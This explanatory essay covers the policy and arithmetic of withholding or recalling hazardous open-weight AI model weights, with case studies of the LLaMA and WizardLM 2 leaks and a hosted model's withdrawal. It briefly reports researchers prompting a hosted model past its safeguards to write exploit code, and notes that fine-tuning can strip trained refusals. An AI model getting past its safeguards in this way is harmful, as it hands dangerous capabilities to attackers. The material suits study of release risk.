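# Hazardous AI model weights: withholding them before release or suppressing them afterwards

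## What are the two strategies, and what does each act on?

An artificial intelligence model of the kind behind modern chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that applies them. During training, software adjusts the weights using many examples until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. From then on, the weights determine what the model does. A developer can offer a hosted model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then cut off any user. Or the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Newspapers often call such models open source, although most developers who publish weights don't release the training code and data.

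Publishing a model's weights has benefits. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Open weights let groups without that much money adapt a model to, say, a minority language or medical note-taking, and run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone. But anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user can switch off a filter that runs alongside the model, and that enough further training can undo any refusals the developer trained into the weights.

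Some model weights may be hazardous, meaning that they would give many people a serious harmful capability they could not easily get otherwise. A developer or government that thinks a model's weights are hazardous can withhold them or try to suppress them. Withholding acts on one set of files held by one organisation, which can leave them unpublished, delay publication, or share them only with approved recipients. Suppression means removing or blocking the weights after they have been published or leaked. It acts on the services that carry other people's copies, and sometimes on the people who have them.

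### The files and how they travel

Weights are stored as ordinary files. A computer copies these files bit for bit, so every copy works exactly like the original. The owner of the original loses nothing when someone makes a copy, and doesn't see it happen.

The file's size depends on the number of weights, also called parameters, and the number of bits used to store each one. Developers commonly use 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight. A compression technique called quantization rounds each weight so that it fits into fewer bits, often 4 (half a byte).

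| Parameters | At 16 bits each | At 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 gigabytes | 8 billion × 0.5 byte = 4 gigabytes |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes | 1 trillion × 0.5 byte = 500 gigabytes |

The smallest of these files downloads in about five minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, and the largest takes a little under two days.

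Real models fit the rule well. For a model of 70 billion parameters, Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) gives 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4. NVIDIA asks for at least 16 gigabytes of memory to run an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured the files of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 958.52 gigabytes, or close to 8 bits per parameter. Its successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, has 2.8 trillion parameters, yet Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, so the published files were already near the compressed size.

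Other people compress the published weights further. A model made by altering published weights, whether through compression or further training, is called a derivative. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) is a 4-bit version of Kimi K2, which the software company dates to 15 July 2025, four days after the original's release. In Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*, a third party offers a later trillion-parameter Kimi model in sizes from about 584 gigabytes down to about 235, the smallest of which uses fewer than 2 bits per parameter. Unlike plain copying, such compression can reduce performance somewhat, but the result fits on an ordinary external drive.

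Developers first publish most weights on a model hub, a website that stores and lists models for download. Hugging Face runs the best known. Every full download puts a complete copy on a disk the hub does not control. The holder can run that copy, alter it, give it to a colleague or put it back online under another name. A re-upload is a copy put online by someone other than the original publisher. Commercial hosts also take copies. When Willison wrote about Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

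Developers can also release weights without using a hub. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. BitTorrent's designers intended that no single party could control it.

### Forms of withholding and of suppression

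Whoever holds all the copies of a model's weights, or can give orders to the holder, can withhold them. Suppression after release mostly relies on chokepoints, which are services that many users depend on and that can refuse to serve them.

| Form | Who can use it | When | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Withholding** | | | |
| No release | Developer, or a government with power over it | Before any outside copy exists | All outside use |
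| Delayed or staged release | The same | Before each widening of access | The date, and the size of the group |
| Gated access | Developer, often with a hub's tools | At each application | Who receives the files, and on what terms |
| Hosted access only | Developer or a host under contract | For as long as the service runs | Use of the model, with no files handed over |
| **Suppression** | | | |
| Deletion by the developer | Original publisher | Any time after publication | The official source |
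| Removal by a hub | Hub, on its own rules or on request | After someone spots the model | Listings on that hub |
| Copyright notice | Whoever claims the rights | After someone finds a copy online | One copy at one address |
| Refusal of service | Hosts, cloud providers, payment processors | When a customer stores, runs or sells the model through them | Use at scale, and sale |
| Delisting | Search engines | After a copy appears online | The path to the copy |
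| Criminal law | Legislatures, police, prosecutors, courts | Once a ban is in force | People who hold or share copies |

Staged release leaves time for problems to emerge while few people have access. NTIA cites an estimate that substantial research into such problems takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6, a hosted model, to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July 2026, but could still have restricted access again because the weights stayed on servers it controlled. A developer that stages the release of the weights themselves loses that option once the files are released.

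Gates vary in strictness. NTIA envisions giving vetted researchers weights that the public does not receive. To download Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* from Hugging Face, a user must agree to share contact information, which gives Meta a record of who downloaded the model but does little to keep a determined person out. Even a strict gate works only if no recipient leaks the weights, as Meta found when its earlier model LLaMA leaked in 2023.

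Licence terms fall between the two strategies, because the developer writes them before release but can use them only afterwards. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above 20 million dollars over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before they use the model commercially. Such a term can be enforced to some extent against a large host with a known address and a legal department. NTIA warns that restrictions on use and redistribution can be hard to enforce, and they are presumably hardest to enforce against an anonymous person who has a copy of the weights.

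A practical disadvantage of suppression is that somebody has to notice a copy before anyone can act on it. Hubs and hosts can search what they store, but nobody can search private disks in general, and only the police could seize a disk, once they have identified its holder.

### Marginal risk and the dispute over the label

Whether weights are hazardous depends on what people could do without them. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk, because lock-picking manuals are widely available. Researchers and regulators therefore speak of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools allow.

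NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. Open weights must make the risk larger than it would be if comparable models stayed closed. The risk must also exceed what less capable models and other technologies, such as search engines, already pose. And future releases must add to the risk from models whose weights are already public, since a restriction can do little about those models.

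The test has a known weakness when releases follow one another, because small increases in risk can compound, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If, for illustration, each release raised the total risk by 5 per cent over the last, ten releases would raise it by 63 per cent, even though each looked tolerable compared with the one before. NTIA itself cautions that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

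People who accept the definition still disagree about where it applies, largely because the answer depends on the baseline. GitHub, which hosts code and models, told NTIA that the comparison should include books and internet search, and that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. Databricks, a data and AI company, wanted open weights allowed even for the most advanced models. Both firms have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, though companies that sell access to hosted models have an interest in seeing them imposed. The debate has continued. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter issue, covered two open letters, one on the importance of open-weight models and the other a call to control the pace of AI development.

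Capabilities are hard to sort into harmful and beneficial ones. Casper and colleagues give the example of offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity, which draw on closely intertwined skills, so weights that help an attacker often also help the people who repair the software.

The baseline also changes over time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the open-weight lag, the time it takes a capability of the best closed model to appear in an open-weight one, is less than a year on prominent benchmarks. It may be shorter for hacking. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model released that February on a set of 70 short tasks. On a long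 simulated attack against a company network, the lag was nearer seven months, though the institute treats that result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios. A capability that only one company has in spring may be in a publicly downloadable model by autumn, and the marginal risk of releasing another model with that capability will then be small.

The timing of the evidence is the most awkward problem. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, and NTIA concedes that proof of a danger serious enough to justify restriction might arrive only after release. Calling weights hazardous before release therefore means predicting what strangers will do with them and what else those people will have available. Withholding always depends on such a prediction, while suppression can sometimes wait for observed harm, although the weights are already public by then.

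### Irreversibility, and three things that "removal" can mean

Bengio and colleagues argue that releasing weights is irreversible because no mechanism exists to roll back all the copies once the public can download them. Hubs such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which makes copies harder to find and puts "a significant barrier" in front of many casual malicious users. Motivated people can still get the model if someone has stored it or hosted it elsewhere. A developer can fix a flaw in a hosted model for all users at once, but people who hold open weights may never install the update.

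According to Casper and colleagues, outside evaluators found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

This argument is strong, but it applies to only one meaning of removal. A person who demands that a model be taken down may want no copies to exist, few people to be able to find a copy, or few people to be able to run one. The first goal is all or nothing, because a single surviving file can be copied any number of times. The other two are matters of degree, so an effort that cuts the number of users by nine tenths has achieved something even if the file survives. A working torrent is proof that a copy exists, but not that removal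 failed in the other two senses.

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between availability and accessibility. A developer makes weights available by publishing them, but they are accessible to someone only if that person has the computing power, money and skill to use them. The paper is about release decisions, but the distinction also applies to removal. For example, a cloud provider that turns a customer away reduces that customer's access to the weights without changing their availability.

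The effect of a refusal by cloud providers depends on the model's size. A compressed model of 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer, so a refusal barely limits its use, while Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight data-centre processors even when compressed. NTIA makes the same distinction when it discusses takedown requests, because large and heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. People also need to find a copy before they can run it. GitHub told NTIA that even for publicly posted material "the default state is obscurity", and that wide availability depends on the platforms that help people discover it. This applies more to an obscure derivative than to a famous model, which anyone can search for by name.

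How much a barrier that stops casual users helps also depends on the kind of harm. It could prevent a good part of the harm caused by large numbers of people with little skill, such as those who use modified image models to make abusive pictures, but it would leave most of the danger from a few skilled and patient attackers.

The *International AI Safety Report*'s case rules out recalling every copy of a published model, but it doesn't settle what enforcement can still do after publication. It also assumes that someone has already downloaded the model and kept or re-hosted it, so that motivated people can still get it. In principle, a developer could delete its files before anyone finished downloading them, and no copy would be outside its control. The practical question is how long the developer has to do this.

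## How quickly do published weights become impossible to recall?

How long a developer has before the first outside download finishes depends on file size and connection speed. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, takes about 35 hours to download over a 100-megabit home line, three and a half hours over a gigabit line, and about 20 minutes over a ten-gigabit data-centre link.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, recall depends on what they do with their copies. Two cases, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Microsoft's WizardLM 2 in 2024, are documented well enough to date the steps and, in places, to time them.

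### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running the models, but researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. By the usual account, somebody posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, a week later, on Friday 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) puts the post at about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time, so the time of the leak is uncertain by up to a day.

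| Date (2023) | Event | Days after the torrent |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA and takes applications for the weights | 7 before |
| 3 March | The torrent appears; someone proposes adding its link to Meta's own documentation on GitHub | 0 |
| 4 March | Someone proposes adding links to copies on Hugging Face | 1 |
| 6 March | Meta asks Hugging Face to remove those copies | 3 |
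| 10 March | Georgi Gerganov releases llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on one's own machine | 7 |
| 20 March | Meta sends GitHub a copyright notice about a download script | 17 |
| 21 March | GitHub posts the notice, having applied it to 403 repositories | 18 |
| 18 July | Meta releases Llama 2, with a licence that allows many commercial uses | 137 |

In the three days before Meta sent its first request, a household with a 100-megabit line could have downloaded all four models a dozen times. Together the models have about 117 billion parameters, or 235 gigabytes at 16 bits, which take a little over five hours to download at that speed. The first people to use a torrent download more slowly than this because only one person has the files, but everyone who finishes can then supply the others. When CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* covered the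 leak, several torrents already offered the model.

Hugging Face complied with Meta's requests, but the torrents had no comparable operator for Meta to ask. The requests also drew attention to the files. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had publicly posted a staff notice about one of them.

Meta's 2023 notice to GitHub took down copies of a script for downloading LLaMA and left the weights where they were, although people often cite it as a removal of LLaMA. *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which a contractor called OpSec Online sent on Meta's behalf, names a single repository (a project folder on GitHub), llama-dl, which held the script. The weights themselves were on another site. The contractor added that, judging by a sample, all or most of the repository's forks (copies under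 other users' accounts) infringed as much as the original. Because the network of copies exceeded 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them, including the original, and took them down within about a day.

The script's author, who goes by shawwn, told The Verge on 6 March that the weights behind it had come from Facebook itself, not 4chan. If so, LLaMA had left Meta's control by more than one route, and removing every copy of the original torrent would not have been enough. GitHub removals can also be temporary. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user who contests a copyright notice gets the material back after 10 to 14 days unless the claimant goes to court. Meta might have lost such a case, because it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since their values are set by a training program rather than a human author.

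It is hard to tell what the removals achieved. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up in the worst possible position, still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Seeking it out took some determination in the first week, because a person had to find a working torrent and then get a raw research model to run. Gerganov's llama.cpp made the model easier to run four days after Meta's requests to Hugging Face.

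Politicians took longer to react. In a letter of 6 June, two US senators asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse such as spam, fraud and malware (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Senator Hawley's office, 2023). Six weeks later Meta released the next generation of the model to the public. After that, few people had a reason to look for the leaked version and Meta had little reason to get copies removed, so the case is no evidence of how well a long and determined campaign of removals would have worked.

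### WizardLM 2, 2024

Microsoft reacted far more quickly but still lost control of the files. WizardLM is a series of models from Microsoft researchers, and the first was derived from LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter model, according to OSAI Index's *WizardLM*. The team announced version 2 on Monday 15 April 2024 and uploaded two models, with 7 billion and 141 billion parameters. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, quoting The Information, gives the day as Tuesday, possibly because of time zones. The sources agree that Microsoft deleted the models within hours.

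WizardLM 2 was withdrawn because its team had missed a required test, not because anyone had found the model dangerous. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, after tests that check, for example, whether it can produce violent or disturbing content. In a post of 16 April, which Android Authority reproduces, the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" the toxicity test. It said it hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new process, and it promised to finish the test and publish again.

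404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model in those few hours and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. One of them was the Hugging Face user alpindale, whose change history for *WizardLM-2-8x22B* dates the upload to 16 April, one day after the announcement. The larger model is 282 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which takes over six hours to download on a 100-megabit line and under 40 minutes on a gigabit one. The people who saved it in full therefore probably had fast connections or started at once.

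A Hugging Face discussion, *winner winner chicken dinner*, gives some idea of who had the model. One user had got the big model "before it was pulled" but expected to wait two days for two other models he needed for an experiment. Others were already running and comparing compressed versions, and one had uploaded a file that helps people compress the model with less loss. They were well-equipped hobbyists who had been waiting for this kind of release. They were annoyed at Microsoft, and some shared what they had made.

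Commercial hosts were as quick. OctoAI, a company that rented out access to open-weight models, had only just launched WizardLM 2 8x22B when Microsoft withdrew it, according to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the model Microsoft's team had made it from, so a Microsoft employee who searched hosts for "WizardLM" could have missed it.

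WizardLM 2 also provides a small natural experiment. The team had uploaded two models and announced a third, with 70 billion parameters, for the coming days, but Microsoft deleted the first two before the third was uploaded. Because of that delay of a few days, outsiders could re-upload the first two models but not the third. One user in the Hugging Face discussion hoped that the team would come back and add it.

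In late July 2026, more than two years after Microsoft deleted the original from Hugging Face, alpindale's re-upload was still public there under its own name, with 9,808 downloads in the previous month. This proves that the deletion didn't recall the model, but not that the re-upload was impossible to remove. It most likely survived because nobody asked Hugging Face to take it down. No account of the episode mentions such a request from Microsoft, which declined to comment to 404 Media, and the page carries Apache 2.0, an open licence that lets anyone pass the files on.

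Microsoft could act within hours because the fault was a missing item on a checklist, which someone at the company could spot without studying the model. Dangerous capabilities take longer to find. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote after the LLaMA leak that such models have "broadly unknown capabilities", and that wide distribution raises the odds of someone discovering a dangerous one. If substantial research into a model's problems takes weeks or months, as in the estimate NTIA cites, the discovery will usually come long after recall has become impossible.

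### What nobody has counted

LLaMA and WizardLM 2 are only two cases, and other episodes add little evidence. In June 2022 the researcher Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, a model he had trained to imitate an extremist section of 4chan, and Hugging Face later removed it. Kilcher had built it from GPT-J, a public model, and published his code, so someone who missed the download could have tried to rebuild it. Halligan's *AI wobbles, leaks* relays accounts that source code for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was accidentally published in 2026 and that copies multiplied despite copyright notices. But that was program code, which is thousands of times smaller than a large model's weights and therefore easier to copy.

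No study seems to have measured how often recall works. That would require sampling models deleted from hubs, including obscure ones, and checking weeks or months later how many had reappeared. Part of the difficulty, according to Casper and colleagues, is that people use open weights in so many separate places that researchers struggle to trace where a model has gone.

Download counts are the nearest substitute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets more than 3 million downloads a month, about 300 times as many as alpindale's copy of WizardLM 2. Neither figure shows how many people have the model, because a server may download the same files every time it restarts, and many people delete a model soon after trying it. Outsiders can also inflate the count. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious imitation of an OpenAI model that showed about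 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, probably because its makers had faked most of them to make it look trustworthy. A hub's count also leaves out copies that people share by torrent or on a drive.

### Why late removal fails

Some simple arithmetic shows why time matters so much. Suppose that *n* people download a model before its developer deletes it, and that each of them later re-shares it in public with probability *q*. One person keeps it private with probability 1 − *q*. If they all decide independently, the chance that no public source survives is

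(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose the chance *q* that any one downloader puts the model back online is 1 per cent. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. With 20 downloaders, the chance that no public source survives is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. With 500 it is about 0.7 per cent. Each person is no more likely to repost the model in the second case, but there are more people who might, and one repost is enough to make it public again.

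By the same formula, at *q* = 1 per cent, the chance of complete removal falls to a half after 69 downloads and to 5 per cent after 298. How soon that happens depends on the download rate. The table assumes that each download is by a different person and that monthly downloads are spread evenly over 30 days, so its results are illustrations, not estimates.

| Downloads per day | Chance of no public source falls to 50% after | Falls to 5% after |
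|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 days | 60 days |
| 100 | 17 hours | 3 days |
| 327 (the WizardLM 2 re-upload in July 2026) | 5 hours | 22 hours |
| 100,000 (gpt-oss-120b) | 1 minute | 4 minutes |

The times in the table exclude the first download, which for a very large model takes longer than the few minutes in the last row. They also depend heavily on *q*. If only one downloader in a thousand re-shares, every time becomes ten times longer, and the developer of a model with 327 downloads a day has two days instead of five hours before the odds are even that someone has re-shared it. At either rate, the developer of a famous model has minutes, while the developer of a model with five downloads a day has weeks or months.

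The same arithmetic applies to gated release. If a developer approves 500 researchers and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, through malice or carelessness, the chance that nobody leaks them is again 0.7 per cent.

The assumption of independence is weak, however, because news of a deletion reaches many downloaders at once. Suppose that half of all deletions attract attention and that each downloader of those models re-shares with probability 2 per cent, while nobody re-shares the rest. The average probability is still 1 per cent, but with 500 downloaders per model, the chance that no public source survives rises from 0.7 per cent to about 50 per cent, because the re-uploads are concentrated on the models that attracted attention. An average survival rate across all deleted models would hide the difference between newsworthy models, which almost always survive, and ignored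 ones, which almost never do.

Differences between downloaders can make complete removal less likely, and in a small group one person's habits can matter more than the size of the group. If each of 20 downloaders has a 1 per cent chance of re-sharing a model, the chance of complete removal is 82 per cent. If one of them is instead a habitual archivist who re-shares nine models in ten, that chance drops to 8 per cent.

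Downloaders also take into account what others have already uploaded. alpindale's page links to another account's re-upload of the smaller WizardLM 2 model instead of offering a second copy. Someone who holds back because a copy is already online may upload one when that copy disappears. The number of public copies on a given day therefore understates how many people would supply one, and a removal that seems complete may prompt a new upload the next day.

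### The removal race

The formula covers the moment of deletion. Afterwards, if somebody keeps asking hubs to take copies down, a race begins between removals and re-uploads. Epidemiologists describe a disease by the number of people whom each patient infects before recovering, and public copies of a model behave in much the same way. Let *a* be the number of re-uploads that one live copy prompts per day, and *t* the number of days before a hub removes it. Each copy then leads to

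*R* = *a* × *t*

new ones. If *R* is above 1, public copies multiply. If it stays below 1, they dwindle.

Suppose each live copy of a model prompts one re-upload every four days (again an invented number). If a hub takes ten days to remove a copy, *R* = 2.5, and one copy grows to almost 100 by the fifth round. If the hub takes two days, *R* = 0.5, and the line usually dies out, with an average of two copies in total, including the original. The hub's staff can't change how much people want the model, but they can change *t* by removing copies faster. To keep *R* below 1, they would have to remove each copy within six hours if it prompted four re-uploads a day, but within a month if it prompted only one a month.

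The LLaMA case provides one figure for how quickly copies spread, but it is for a small script, llama-dl, rather than for the weights. When GitHub acted on Meta's notice, llama-dl had 402 related repositories, so each copy had been prompting new ones much faster than anybody removed them. *R* for the weights was surely far lower, because forking a script takes a click and re-uploading 235 gigabytes takes hours. GitHub was still able to remove the related repositories all at once, because it records which repository each fork came from. No such record exists when someone uploads weights from their own disk under a new name.

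Takedowns don't reach private copies, and anyone who holds one can post it later. Suppose that 500 people keep the files and 1 per cent of them post a copy in a given year, which makes five new uploads. If hubs remove every copy after two days and *R* is 0.5, each upload leads to two copies in total, including the first. The weights would then be on a public hub for at most 20 days in the year. Recall would still have failed, because 500 private copies would exist and anyone else could get the weights by waiting for a new upload. But someone who looked on a random day would find nothing about 19 times in 20. These figures depend on hubs noticing new copies within two days, year after year, which is a strong assumption.

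They also assume that somebody can remove the copy. A torrent has no host who could take the files down, so *t* is limited only by how long people keep sharing them. When they stop, the cause is lack of interest rather than enforcement. llama.garden, which lists torrents of AI models, has a button for reporting that nobody is sharing a model any more and that its files can't be downloaded. The site's designers evidently expected this to happen, but the button doesn't measure how often it does.

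### Does "within hours" hold for less popular models?

A few days after WizardLM 2's release, 404 Media concluded that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet". It was almost certainly right that the model could not be recalled. Several people outside Microsoft had complete copies, at least one commercial host was running the model, and hobbyists were compressing it for smaller machines. No order from Microsoft could have reached all of them. But the common claim that any published model becomes permanent within hours goes far beyond the evidence.

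LLaMA and WizardLM 2 were unusually desirable. CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public. WizardLM 2's developers claimed that their large model came close to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the best hosted models. Both came from famous companies and already had an audience with the skill and disk space to save them. By the arithmetic above, models like these would be impossible to recall within hours under almost any plausible value of *q*.

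The cases on record are also the ones in which removal was least likely to work. Journalists wrote about WizardLM 2 because its deletion had failed so visibly. A model deleted after eleven downloads would not make headlines, and most people who would have wanted it would not know it had existed. Nobody knows how many removals have succeeded unnoticed.

The little that is known about obscure models suggests that some disappear. *LibreAGI* (Park, 2026) describes a members' archive with 33 entries that rewards people for keeping rare copies, on the reasoning that a model deleted by its uploader is gone unless someone has saved it. People who go to that trouble must think there is a real chance of losing models. This is weak evidence, because the originals of everything in the archive were still on Hugging Face when Park checked. Such an archive also makes obscure models less likely to disappear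 in future, since its members act as the one committed archivist among 20 downloaders.

Quick removal could therefore succeed for a model few people have noticed, such as a new derivative from an unknown account or a file an employee uploaded by mistake. The developer or hub would have to act while downloads were still in the tens, and preferably without publicity. But publicity is hard to avoid. From a public apology such as the WizardLM team's, everybody who has a copy learns that it has just become scarce. GitHub published Meta's notice with the address of the repository Meta wanted removed. Outsiders can use such notices to check whether companies abuse the procedure, but anyone who reads them also learns which files to look for.

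## What does withholding achieve, and how long does it last?

A developer that offers only a hosted model has no outside copies to track down, and it keeps controls that it would give up by publishing the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists these controls as monitoring use, limiting the number of requests, investigating abuse, cutting off accounts, updating safeguards and retiring the model.

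Monitoring matters most, because a developer can't respond to abuse it hasn't noticed. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could detect and study attempts to get round the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the policy harmed its standing with customers. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records and can't switch the model off, which Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 three days after the launch.

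### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend software and infrastructure. According to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme.

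On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

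Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The public had gone without it for about 18 days, which *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds down to two weeks.

Anthropic used the time to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. From 1 July every user had the new classifier, whether they wanted it or not. In August Anthropic loosened a different safeguard just as easily. Fable 5 passes risky-looking biology questions to a weaker model, and according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a rewritten classifier cut these handovers by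 about 85 per cent.

It is less clear that the withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The order left Anthropic's other models running, so anybody who wanted the exploit could have got it from one of them while Fable 5 was off. Anthropic was defending its product, though. Commerce officials may also have worried that the same trick would unlock more of Mythos 5's capabilities. Anthropic says the trick didn't, and that government testers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but outsiders can't check either claim.

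The power to withdraw a model is also dangerous in itself. One letter to Anthropic cut off every lawful user of a product that, by the company's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes how the letter, sent secretly, without warning and on a doubtful legal basis, effectively withdrew the technology worldwide. Users could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later. Anthropic complied with the order, but said that a government should block unsafe models only through a transparent process set out in statute.

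Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the order led foreign governments and companies to see dependence on American AI as a risk. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and redistribute it, and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a response to the order, but only the timing and the advertising could have been, because nobody can train such a model in a day. The claim of borderless access has some basis, because no government can switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 that a company runs on its own machines. For the same reason, nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be hazardous.

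### How developers decide what to publish

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University graduates had published a replica of the full model in August, so the delay effectively lasted about six months rather than nine. No disaster followed, and critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger. The harmless outcome doesn't prove that the caution was a mistake, because OpenAI had looked for misuse at each stage and could still have held back the larger versions.

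OpenAI relied on pre-release tests for gpt-oss in 2025. It postponed publication twice that summer, the second time for extra safety tests. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI's researchers trained the model further to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking and to stop it refusing requests. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its own threshold for high risk. In biology, the altered model was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

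Testing an altered model makes sense because people who download the weights can alter them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends such worst-case tests. Its paper *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names two techniques as especially important: audits with full access to the weights, and filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In an experiment with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group, UK AISI found that filtering could be over ten times more effective against hostile retraining than defences added after training. Filtering might let a developer publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. It would probably work better for a narrow subject such as a class of pathogens than for hacking, where defenders need the harmful knowledge too.

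A test before release can only predict what people will be able to do with the weights later. OpenAI's team could try only the methods it knew in 2025, while people who have the weights can keep trying better ones for years. OpenAI also wanted to publish the model, and it was the one that decided whether the results were good enough.

### Proposals for tiers and mandatory tests

Several proposals would limit developers' freedom to decide alone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers release a model openly only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. It points out that without a common standard, one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous.

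Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Anyone could download models meant for learning. Users would have to register for more capable models meant for research and development, on terms that tighten as capability rises. Developers would offer the most capable models only through hosted or similarly controlled access. An independent body would assess each model's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and the model would go in the strictest tier that any of these indicated. This rule is cautious, perhaps too cautious, because a modest model offered for operational work in aviation or finance would go in the strictest tier for its field alone.

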